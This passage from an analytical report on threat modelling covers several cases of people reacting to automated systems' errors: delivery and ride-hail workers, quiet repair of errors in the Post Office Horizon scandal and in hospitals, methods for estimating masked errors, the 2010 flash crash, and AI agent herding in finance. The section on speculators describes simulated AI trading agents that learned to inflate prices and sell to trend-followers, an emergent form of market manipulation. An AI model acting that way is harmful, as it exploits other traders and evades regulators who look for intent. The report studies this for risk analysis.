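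The platforms also eased penalties for late deliveries. Ji (2026) dates the removal of these penalties to early 2026. In November, 中国宁波网's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026) reported that Meituan and Taobao Flash had ended all pay deductions for lateness, and that Meituan's system could add time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as when a restaurant is slow or a customer can't be reached. These changes were among the agreements on work rules and algorithms that 18 companies had signed, which cover more than 25 million workers. Riders now have less reason to hurry, but being paid per order still gives them some.

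The platform itself may use up the extra time. *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* (韩, 2026) reported that some riders were taking more orders after the pause began, while most customers noticed no difference. According to 陆, Meituan's dispatch system could also use the red-light data to send orders first to riders with more time to spare. 虎嗅 warns that this extra work could use up the safety margin, leaving riders no spare time when something goes wrong. More orders per rider may just reflect better routes, so an analyst should check riding speeds and how many orders riders carry at once before deciding whether the margin has gone.

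Customers may also keep calling, because the pause changes the deadline the platform holds the rider to but not the estimated arrival time the customer sees. Meituan told Han that it would look into showing customers when their rider is waiting at a light.

Taobao Flash prefers longer limits overall, and a manager there told 新华社 that trials of a 30-minute minimum in some cities had worked well. A minimum applies however fast riders go, so it also limits a ratchet. But a Beijing regulator explained in 央视新闻's *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解“内卷式”竞争* (2026) that the law does not settle whether a delivery should take 25, 30 or 40 minutes, which is one reason officials negotiated with the platforms. A negotiated limit is probably easier to abandon than a legal one if competition intensifies.

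### Drivers and couriers who game the system

Workers sometimes change the data on purpose. Ride-hail apps raise fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told the television station WJLA that they switched off their Uber and Lyft apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised the fare, and then the drivers switched the apps back on.

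The log-off corrects an error if the usual fare is too low to cover the drivers' time, including the wait at the airport. Otherwise, drivers would gradually stop coming, and passengers would face a real shortage. But if enough drivers were willing to work at the usual fare, the shortage is false and passengers pay more without benefit. Software that learns from this false shortage to predict another at that hour might also send more drivers to the airport, where each would get fewer trips and have more reason to join the next log-off.

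Couriers can also influence prices by declining low offers. In the United States, an online group called #DeclineNow urged couriers for the delivery app DoorDash to turn down orders that paid less than about $7. The platform can learn useful information about a particular job from refusals. Suppose an agent offers $4 for a delivery that it estimates will take 15 minutes, but couriers always have to wait another 20 minutes at the restaurant. If they refuse until the offer reaches $8, the price starts to reflect the wait.

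Refusals make things worse when the agent just passes the same offer from one courier to the next while the food gets cold. Eventually a newcomer who doesn't know the restaurant may accept, and the agent then has a record of someone doing the job for $4. A fixed minimum may also rule out fair offers, such as $5 for a five-minute trip. The analyst should check what the platform does after a refusal, and whether couriers refuse only the jobs that take too long or all the low-paying ones.

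Many workers can't realistically refuse work. At the time of the 2020 investigation, Meituan's gig riders could reject orders, but the platform limited the choices of those who did so too often. Riders also told the magazine that if they turned down a delivery, someone else would always take it. *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (刘, 张 and 周, 2026), a study of drivers in four Chinese cities, found that ride-hail drivers commonly "nurture" their accounts to keep their priority in dispatch, while their income no longer matches the work they put in.

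Drivers who fear losing priority will probably accept some fares they would otherwise refuse. The platform then records a high acceptance rate and has no sign that the fares are too low. To measure the effect of this fear, a platform could let a random group of drivers refuse offers without penalty for a month, then compare the fares they accept with those other drivers accept.

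## Finding errors that people quietly repair

When someone quietly corrects an agent's mistake, the record contains only a correct result. By contrast, when a rider speeds or a driver refuses a fare, the platform at least has a record of the fast trip or the refusal.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. Staff fix 95% of those 200 errors, so customers see 10. When the staff get busy and fix only 80%, customers see 40. A manager would probably conclude that the agent had become four times worse, although it hadn't changed.

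| Situation | Wrong outputs | Repaired | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Staff are busy | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Agent gets twice as bad, staff work harder | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| Twice as many outputs, no more repairs | 400 | 190 | 210 |

The number of visible errors equals the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the share of errors that staff don't repair. Ten visible errors in 10,000 outputs could come from an agent that is wrong 0.1% of the time with nobody repairing anything, or from one that is wrong 10% of the time with staff who repair 99% of its errors. The difference matters when a company expands an agent's work. In the last row, a manager who has seen 10 errors in 10,000 outputs will expect 20 in 20,000, but will get 210 if the staff were already repairing as many as they could.

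Repairs also take time that nobody has set aside. At three minutes each, 190 repairs take nine and a half hours a day. If the staff lose an hour and a half of that, they can make only 160, which is the busy day in the table. Suppose the same staff also answer complaints, which they do first, and each visible error takes them ten minutes. One extra visible error then uses up the time for 3.3 repairs, so 3.3 more errors get out (a loop gain of 3.3), and before long nearly all 200 errors will reach customers. Once staff have no spare time, errors multiply like this whenever a complaint takes longer than a repair. London's ambulance service learned how much its staff's manual corrections had mattered only after the corrections stopped in October 1992.

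### Horizon

The best-documented case of masking is Horizon, the conventional, non-AI accounting system that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Postmasters, who run local branches under contract, recorded their sales and payments on it. At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, they compared the branch's cash and stock with the amounts Horizon had calculated.

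If the branch had less than Horizon expected, the contract required the postmaster to "make good" the shortfall by paying it to the Post Office. The postmaster could instead ask for time to pay, according to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling on a claim by more than 500 postmasters. The Post Office could then deduct the money from the postmaster's pay over 12 months.

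Bugs sometimes made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist, and many postmasters paid them. The accounts then balanced, and the branch could start the next period with a clean record. In this report's terms, the postmaster had masked the error. The payment didn't reduce the harm, because the postmaster lost real money covering a false shortfall.

Post Office staff also masked errors, in a less harmful way. They could send a branch a "transaction correction", an entry that corrects its accounts. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system since 2010, but nobody identified it until 2015. It affected outreach branches, a small part of the network, and caused an error of about £25,000 in one branch's accounts. The Post Office corrected 114 cases. Its barrister argued that this showed the safeguards worked, since staff had corrected the branches' accounts before anyone found the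 bug. Coyne, the postmasters' computing expert, replied that it had still taken five years to find the bug. Each case had looked like a mistake by the branch, so staff could correct one after another without suspecting a common cause.

Fraser agreed with Coyne that the fault lay in the system, and used an invented example to explain why later corrections can't prove that software is sound. In the example, an accounting system has ten built-in safeguards and a complaints department. All ten safeguards fail, a customer complains, and the department corrects the account. The department has done well, but its correction isn't evidence that the software works.

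### How clean accounts became evidence

The Post Office's expert, Worden, tried to calculate the chance that bugs had caused the postmasters' losses. Horizon had produced about 3 million sets of monthly accounts. Worden took a bug that had occurred 16 times, allowed for the claimants' smaller branches, and put the chance of it hitting a particular claimant in a particular month at about 2 in a million. He concluded that there would have to be 50,000 such bugs for even a one-in-ten chance.

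Masking affects this calculation because the 16 occurrences are only the ones somebody detected. A false shortfall that a postmaster paid without complaint would count among the 3 million as a normal set of accounts. If postmasters had quietly paid 95% of the false shortfalls, the true number would be 320 and the chance 40 in a million. Even then, Worden's method would require 2,500 bugs, so masking alone doesn't explain why the answer was so far off.

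Fraser rejected the method mainly for other reasons. Bugs did not affect branches at random, since some affected only outreach branches or foreign currency sales. The claimants were not a random sample either, because they had joined the case because they believed that Horizon had caused their shortfalls. Worden had also relied on Horizon's "good in-service record over 18 years", which was itself in dispute. Fraser compared the method to arguing that Horizon must be mostly right because most accounts had drawn no complaint. An analyst who estimates an agent's error rate from complaints makes a similar mistake.

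### What the Post Office concealed

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it was in use, and that their complaints grew louder over the years. Postmasters' silence therefore can't explain why the system's faults stayed hidden. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Several Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. Yet for all practical purposes the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

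Many postmasters paid because the contract and the threat of losing their branch left them little choice. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls, and the inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The payments removed individual errors from the accounts. But a threat model that recorded this as "staff failed to report errors" would blame the wrong people, because the Post Office denied the pattern when people pointed it out.

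The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet set out its evidence on who knew what. In July its chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five volumes of its report were "some months away". In mid-November the inquiry's home page still listed only the first volume.

Few organisations will prosecute the people who use their AI agent, but the same incentive exists wherever the person who finds an error has to pay for it. A courier who loses pay when an agent gives the wrong address has good reason to drive to the right one and say nothing. An error can also look like the user's own mistake, as happened with Horizon. Fraser found that Fujitsu regularly recorded "user error" as a catch-all and rarely, if ever, ruled it out, which suited Fujitsu.

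### Hospital workarounds

Hospital staff can also hide the fact that a check never took place. In many hospitals, nurses scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband so that a computer can confirm that the two match. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a study in several hospitals, cites earlier work by Koppel and colleagues that documented 15 types of workaround in such systems. Some nurses attached patients' barcodes to the computer cart, and others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them round together.

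A nurse who scans a barcode on the cart gets the same confirmation as one who scans the patient's wristband. The computer has compared the medicine with the right prescription, but nobody has checked who is in the bed. A hospital that judged the system by its share of successful scans would still count this one. Skipping the wristband usually does no harm, because the nurse knows the patient.

Koppel and colleagues also found 31 causes of these workarounds, and a hospital would probably find the causes more useful than the 15 types. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, lists problems such as missing or unusable barcodes, poor network connections and steps that don't fit the way nurses work. If a wristband won't scan and the nurse finds another way to give the medicine on time, the people who print the wristbands may never hear about the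 failed scan.

Staff can also change what counts as an error. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, an earlier review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining them. An analyst who only counts reports would see this as an improvement.

Generative AI makes silent repair even easier, because its output is often a draft. An employee who corrects a wrong figure in an AI-written report before sending it leaves no sign of the error. The study of 802 developers described earlier also misses such repairs, because errors that developers corrected before submitting the AI's code would appear in neither the reverts nor the bug fixes.

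### Whether quiet repair is a good thing

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems running when conditions change, would object to treating all this as a problem. They argue that no designer can foresee every situation, so systems are safe largely because people adjust, improvise and fix problems. In the first example, an investigator who looked only at the 10 visible errors would miss the 190 times someone prevented one. A manager who then banned unofficial fixes, or disciplined people for them, would make the system more dangerous.

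The usual reply is that quiet repair keeps designers from learning about faults. The faults then go unfixed, so staff have to keep correcting the errors, and the corrections can stop when those staff are ill, busy or made redundant. Repair can also move the cost onto people who can't afford it, as it did with the postmasters.

Both sides can accept that people should go on repairing errors and that someone should count the repairs, but counting takes time. If recording a repair takes one minute, recording 190 a day takes more than three hours, in which staff could have made 63 more repairs. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the same fault recurs. Developers could do little with a record of 190 unrelated slips. But if one fault causes half of them, a few days of records could save staff nearly five hours of repairs every day. The 114 Dalmellington corrections involved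 a recurring fault. An organisation that doesn't know whether its faults recur can start by recording every repair for one week.

### Comparing the output with the final result

The cheapest method is to save what the agent produced and compare it with what people finally sent, paid or did. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 outputs in a day and staff change 600 of them. Many of these changes will be matters of taste, so an analyst reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 30 corrected a real error. That suggests staff made about 180 repairs that day.

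An override log, which records each time someone rejects or changes the agent's decision, works in much the same way. Overrides may fall because the agent has improved or because people have stopped checking, so a high number is more informative than a fall. Fujitsu staff working on Horizon closed more than 10,000 transactions a week by hand after the Post Office's records disagreed with those of a client, such as a bank. These were fewer than one in 3,000 transactions, and many of the mismatches had harmless causes, such as a lost message. But Coyne, who had designed banking systems, had never seen so much human intervention needed, and Fraser accepted that this was a sign something was going wrong.

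Logs don't record repairs that people make outside the system. Horizon's records could not show that a postmaster's payment came from savings. But a repair sometimes leaves a trace elsewhere. If people pay for losses that never happened, the organisation will end up with money it can't explain. The Post Office held unexplained surpluses in what it called a suspense account, and could add them to its profits after three years. Fraser considered Worden's failure to take this into account a serious omission.

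### Planting errors

An analyst can measure the repair rate directly by planting errors with known right answers and counting how many staff catch. The experiment with coding agents described earlier did this with dangerous commands. Suppose staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors and miss 40 real ones each day. Those 40 are about a fifth of the agent's errors, so it makes about 200 a day. Because the sample is only 100 planted errors, the real number could be anywhere from 140 to 300.

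The estimate becomes less precise as staff catch more errors. If they catch 95 of the 100 planted errors and 10 real errors get out, the central estimate is again 200, but the range is now about 90 to 460. With 1,000 planted errors, of which staff catch 950, the range narrows to 150 to 260. Planting 1,000 errors over 50 working days means 20 a day, or about a tenth more work for the people who make the repairs.

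Planted errors can also show how much masking occurs. If staff fix 95 planted errors but report only 12, about seven out of eight repairs go unrecorded.

The main weakness is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Testers tend to invent mistakes that are easy to describe, such as a delivery time in the past, and staff will catch more of these than of the plausible ones. Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors, or resent them if nobody has said that tests take place. Someone also has to remove every planted error that staff miss before it reaches a customer or patient.

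### Watching and asking

An observer who spends a shift with the staff can see workarounds that no log records, such as a barcode attached to a cart. Observation is slow, though, and people may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching. It also works badly for rare errors. If a fault affects one output in 1,000 and the observer sees 300 outputs, there is a 74% chance that none of them will contain it. Observation is therefore better for learning how people repair errors than for counting the repairs.

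Staff will tell an analyst a lot under protected reporting, which lets them report an error or a workaround without being punished, charged or blamed for it. Horizon had roughly the opposite arrangement, since postmasters who reported a shortfall were treated as owing the money. Fraser noted that if the Post Office wanted postmasters to help it discover bugs, it should have been open with them about the bugs it knew of. Someone other than the software's supplier should review the reports and decide who was at fault, because the supplier has an interest in blaming the user.

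The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. Reports will rise when people start to trust the scheme, and will probably fall in the busiest weeks, when people make the most repairs and have the least time to report them.

### Estimating what everyone missed

All of these methods can miss errors that nobody notices. If two reviewers check the same outputs separately, the overlap in the errors they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch have marks.

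Suppose two people each check the same 2,000 outputs before staff have touched them. Reviewer A finds 30 errors and reviewer B finds 24, of which 18 are the same. B has found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all errors, then B's 24 must come from a total of 24/0.6, or 40. The general formula is:

total errors = (A's errors × B's errors)/errors both found

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they probably missed about four. Forty errors in 2,000 outputs is 2%, the agent's true error rate in this example. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 36 and 45.

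The calculation assumes that one reviewer is no more or less likely to find an error if the other has found it. But some errors are obvious and both reviewers find them, while others are subtle and both miss them. If the 2,000 outputs contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could have recognised, the estimate would still be 40, although the true total would be 60. Letting B see A's notes also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the overlap. The estimate can be too high when the reviewers have different skills. If A mostly catches wrong addresses and B mostly catches wrong times, they might have only 10 finds in common, and the formula would give 72.

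An AI model could be the second reviewer, but a model similar to the agent may well miss the same errors. Someone also has to confirm that each item the reviewers marked is an error, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises will inflate the estimate.

To find an error like the Dalmellington bug, the analyst needs a second source, such as a bank's own records or a count of the cash. More reviewers wouldn't have helped much if all they had was the branch's accounts, because each would have seen what looked like a careless postmaster. In the grocery shop, the delivery log will look perfect to any number of reviewers because the packers quietly start ten minutes early. The simplest way to find that error is to check when they arrive.

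## Judging when traders will react together

When someone quietly repairs an error, few other people see it. In a market, everyone sees the price, so thousands of traders can react to one error within seconds, and each reaction moves the price that the others are watching.

Many of these reactions reduce the error. If an agent sells too many shares and pushes the price below what they are worth, other traders will buy them and the price will recover. This depends on liquidity, which is how easily people can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price much. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $10.00 and another 1,000 at each cent below. A sale of 3,000 shares lowers the price to $9.98. If buyers want only 100 shares at each cent, the same sale lowers it to $9.71.

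Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference and try not to hold much of what they buy for long. When they get worried, most can offer worse prices or stop trading. Other traders use stop-loss orders, instructions to sell at whatever price is available once the price falls to a set level. A drop to $9.71 would trigger any stop-loss orders set at $9.80, and those sales would lower the price further.

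### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" predates AI agents, and the trading software involved mostly followed rules that people had written. The main official account is a September 2010 report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report at length.

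The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous that a European government might default. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy the E-Mini had fallen from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | A person chose the algorithm |
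| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, build up about 3,300 contracts; other traders buy too | Mostly software |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, the fund's algorithm speeds up, and the price falls about 3% | Mostly software |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but buy only 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% | Software |
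| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts the E-Mini for five seconds | An automatic rule |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | The E-Mini recovers, but some shares and funds collapse | Software and people |

The fund's algorithm set its selling pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This was the first-order error, or at least a poor choice for that afternoon. As high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. If each contract it sold had led to ten trades, it would have sold 0.9 more contracts in the next minute as a result, a loop gain of 0.9.

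The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares or funds that tracked the index. By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-Mini had shrunk to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level.

### Why traders stayed away

As prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told the regulators' staff what they had considered.

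Some suspected that the prices were wrong, and they had reason to. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that from 2:44 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late. A firm that buys at an old price may lose money immediately.

Traders also had to check their losses for the day, their risk limits (caps on how much a firm may hold or lose), and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some worried that exchanges would cancel trades. Suppose a firm buys a $40 share for $15 and sells it for $38 when the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it doesn't have. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40, but let many other bad trades stand.

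Because so many kinds of securities fell at once, several firms also feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". Nobody could rule this out in a minute or two, and a firm that kept buying risked losing far more than the few minutes' profit it would give up by waiting.

Some firms offered worse prices, some stopped buying, and some traded by hand but could handle only a few securities. Other market makers, who normally fill small investors' orders themselves, sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining buyers. In some securities, the only offers left were "stub quotes", and some shares sold for a penny. Market makers post these placeholder prices to meet a duty to quote, and never expect to trade at them.

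An invented example shows how caution by each firm can empty a market of buyers. Ten market makers face a sale of 500 contracts, and each can buy at most 100. If all ten stay, each buys 50. Five can leave without harm, because the other five can buy 100 each. If a sixth leaves, the remaining four cannot absorb the whole sale, because each would have to buy 125. A firm that sees five others leave therefore has good reason to go next. Each limit is sensible for the firm that set it, so a regulator who inspected the firms one by one would find nothing wrong.

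The damage was uneven, so an average for the whole market would hide most of it. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) states that exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades.

### The five-second halt

The exchange's halt was a circuit breaker, which starts when the next trade would trigger a series of stop-loss orders that could move the E-Mini by more than 6 points. After the five-second pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price rose.

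CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the halt with letting traders add the liquidity that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its claim. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was rising. The recovery therefore didn't depend on the fund stopping, but on others having become willing to buy.

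Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate a rumour or ring a colleague. The pause probably helped mainly by breaking the loop between programs and by giving software and traders already at their screens time to place new orders. We can't tell from a single event whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

The halt also applied only to futures. Most of the collapse in individual shares happened after it, as people decided whether to return. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges didn't have to do the same. In May 2010 the regulators' staff were still considering whether the slowdowns had attracted buyers or sent impatient sellers to exchanges with even fewer buyers. An analyst who adds a halt to a threat model should check where else people can trade while it lasts.

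### How much of the crash was human

CME Group disputed the importance of the large sale. In a response quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. It called the sale a legitimate hedge (protection against losses on the fund's other investments) and argued that the market's mood was already clear.

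The percentages are a weak argument because high-frequency traders had inflated the volume by trading the same contracts repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 (44%) sold by the fund. Investors who wanted to hold more bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for intermediaries and arbitrageurs to buy. High-frequency traders as a group rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts.

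But the size of the sale alone doesn't explain the crash either. Within the previous year, the same fund manager had made a sale at least as large without a crash, but had taken about five hours and done part of it by hand. In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of worsening the imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this kind of deception in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

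*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines how high-frequency traders behaved in the E-Mini. It concludes that these traders did not trigger the crash, but their response to the selling made prices more volatile. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC, so the study isn't a fully independent check on the official account. Still, it suggests that ordinary behaviour can be dangerous in unusual conditions, since the traders were keeping their holdings small as usual.

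The test used for London's ambulance system also helps here. If every person had kept behaving as before, the E-Mini would probably still have plunged between 2:41 and 2:45:28, because the loop ran between programs. People had made the plunge more likely by choosing the algorithm and withdrawing offers earlier in the day. The collapse in individual shares depended much more on human reactions, although software had paused first. The 15 minutes after the halt therefore offer better evidence of second-order human responses than the plunge before it, though they get less attention.

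### October 1987

Human reactions played a larger part in October 1987, when traders had days to think about what a formula would do. Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting losses by selling shares as prices fell. In a simple version, a manager who wants to keep a $100 fund above $80 puts three times the $20 difference, or $60, into shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 and the difference is $14. The fund should now hold $42 in shares but has $54, so the manager sells $12 worth, a fifth of the original $60.

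*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under such formulas, and that a handful of them did much of the selling. If they had all used the simple version, a 10% fall would have required them to sell $12–18 billion.

Other traders could make similar estimates. The presidential task force that investigated the crash found that the prospect of more selling by portfolio insurers encouraged other institutions to sell first. Prices had dropped sharply the previous week, and traders had a weekend to consider what would come next. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by more than a fifth.

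In 2010, people mostly made things worse by staying away, and in 1987 by selling early. The remedies differ too. A five-second halt can interrupt a loop between programs, but traders who expect a large sale on Monday morning will still expect it five seconds later. Telling them how large the sale is and that it follows a formula may help more, because otherwise they may think the sellers know bad news.

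### AI agents and herding in 2026

In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify swings in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. Breeden added that trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The warning is therefore about the future, and nobody has yet documented a crash caused by trading agents of this kind.

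The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks, to simulate which design choices make AI agents herd. It has also run exercises in which financial firms learn of each other's actions over several rounds and can change their plans. These exercises are better suited to studying second-order responses because they include people. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

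Agents won't necessarily herd more than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment that gave language models a trading task first used with finance professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own hints and copy the others. The models followed their hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals' decisions.

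When told to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, although they still passed up most of them. They also joined more cascades that lost money. A company would probably give its trading agent a similar instruction, so tests of an agent without one may understate herding. These results come from real models and real people, but in an artificial market.

### A simulation of AI-managed savings

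An October 2026 paper by Kohli, an independent researcher, simulates a market in which AI agents manage many households' savings. The agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models. The simulation uses 20 large US companies, with returns drawn from 1990–2022.

In the standard case, agents manage 5% of the market (their exposure share). Half of the agents cut their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve those shareholdings after a 15% loss. Almost the only human reaction in the model is that clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, which prompts more trading.

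Kohli measured how far agents selling together push prices down, using the five-day fall that happens only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client monthly. Yet a 15% share raised yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so someone watching only volatility would miss the risk.

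The agents' opinions were very alike. If each opinion is partly personal to the client (a share h), and a share ρ of the rest is common to all AI providers, the number of effectively independent opinions among a very large number of clients is:

N = 1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

H measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a monopoly. Kohli set h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48, and used chatbot usage in September 2026 to set H at 0.66. These values give about 2.0 independent opinions, no matter how many millions of clients there are. Spreading the clients across a very large number of small providers would raise that number only to about 3.5.

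A wider choice of providers didn't reduce joint selling, because opinions mostly led traders to move money from one share to another, whereas the risk rules triggered sales of everything at once.

| Measure | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | None detected (±5%) |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% |
| Random variation in each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over 5 or 10 days | −24% or −36% |
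| Risk rules that differ between agents | −43% to −52% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it gets heavy | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, the most varied rules and a medium cap together | −63% |

The tightest cap was in force on 54% of days, which makes it more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. In the combination, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days. Varying the settings worked best when agents reacted to volatility, and slower trading worked best when they reacted to losses.

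Having several providers did help when only one made a mistake. A false, pessimistic reading of the news lowered prices by 1.05% if it affected a provider with 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it affected one of ten equal providers. This may be the most useful of Kohli's results for a threat model that starts from one agent's error.

Kohli also replayed past crises. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 fall of 39.7% became about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The 2008 fall became slightly shallower, because agents sold early and bought again before the lowest point. The size of these effects is uncertain. Joint selling was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, though both appear to use the same standard case. The percentage changes are probably more reliable than the levels, since Kohli compared each measure with its value in an otherwise identical market.

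A bigger weakness of Kohli's model is that it leaves out the market makers of 2010. A formula stands in for all other investors, so prices move more in volatile times, but nobody decides to leave or to buy a bargain. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper, lets market makers protect themselves as AI trading grows, and the risk then rises faster than the agents' share of the market. When the paper holds market makers' behaviour fixed, this acceleration disappears. In Kohli's model, doubling the agents' share raises joint selling by only about 40%. The results differ mainly because the models use different assumptions about how everyone else behaves, and an analyst would most need to measure that behaviour.

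Market makers who leave may be slow to return. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold at which they stop supplying liquidity, and conditions must improve beyond that threshold before they come back (hysteresis). This result is also theoretical, but it would explain how a brief error could leave a market thin even after it is corrected.

### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

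An agent can also profit from predictable human reactions. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by a team from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The agents learn by trial and error, keeping a table of how much profit each action tends to bring in each situation. A more advanced version also plans ahead.

Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The planning agents buy heavily together and push the price to $110. Trend-followers, who buy because the price is rising, join in. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back to $105. In the simulations, the agents learned this pattern without communicating or being told to manipulate prices.

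The agents are making money, so from their owners' point of view there is no first-order error. A threat model that starts only from mistakes would leave this case out. The trend-followers amplify the price move, and the agents have learned to rely on that amplification. Regulators would also find this case harder to detect, because they usually look for messages or intent, and it involves neither.

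Goldstein argues that such results should apply to real markets, because an algorithm can't distinguish them from simulations. This is persuasive about the algorithms but less so about the traders they exploit, who are also simulated. Real trend-followers might stop following trends after losing money, and other traders might bet against the bubble. Goldstein's slides for the same talk suggest that people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

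In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) fears a more lasting imbalance, in which agents learn how people respond but people can't anticipate the agents. He proposes separate markets that keep a human fallback. The experience of 2010 supports having a fallback, but traders who switched to manual trading then could cover only a few securities.

### Signs that reactions will be joint

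An analyst can look for four conditions, using records from calm periods and interviews with traders.

Shared signals make people react at the same time. The number of firms matters less than the number of separate data feeds, models and risk formulas they use. If thirty firms use one price feed, a delay in that feed will worry all of them at once. If one provider makes a mistake, its share of clients gives a first estimate of how many people the mistake will reach.

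When many firms sell at similar limits, a small fall in prices can trigger a large sale. The analyst can ask firms at what loss or volatility they sell or pause, then add up the likely sales at price falls of 5%, 10% and 15%. If sales jump at one level, and buyers normally absorb only a fraction of that amount, prices may drop sharply once they reach that level. Firms may not want to reveal their limits to each other, so a regulator may have to collect them.

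Fear of being last to leave gives traders a reason to act before they have any evidence. It is strongest when the first to leave lose little and the last lose a lot, as in the example of the ten market makers. In an exercise, the analyst can tell traders that a third of their competitors have left, then two-thirds, and see when they would follow. Because no money is at stake, traders may say they would stay longer than they actually would.

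Finally, the analyst should check whether any firm must keep offering to buy as prices fall, and at what price. In 2010 a market maker could meet its duty by offering to buy shares at a penny each. A useful rule would require offers close to the last price and specify how many shares the firm must buy, but a firm that keeps buying in a real collapse could go bankrupt. Where no firm has such a duty, the analyst should assume that there may not be as many buyers during a fall as on quiet days.

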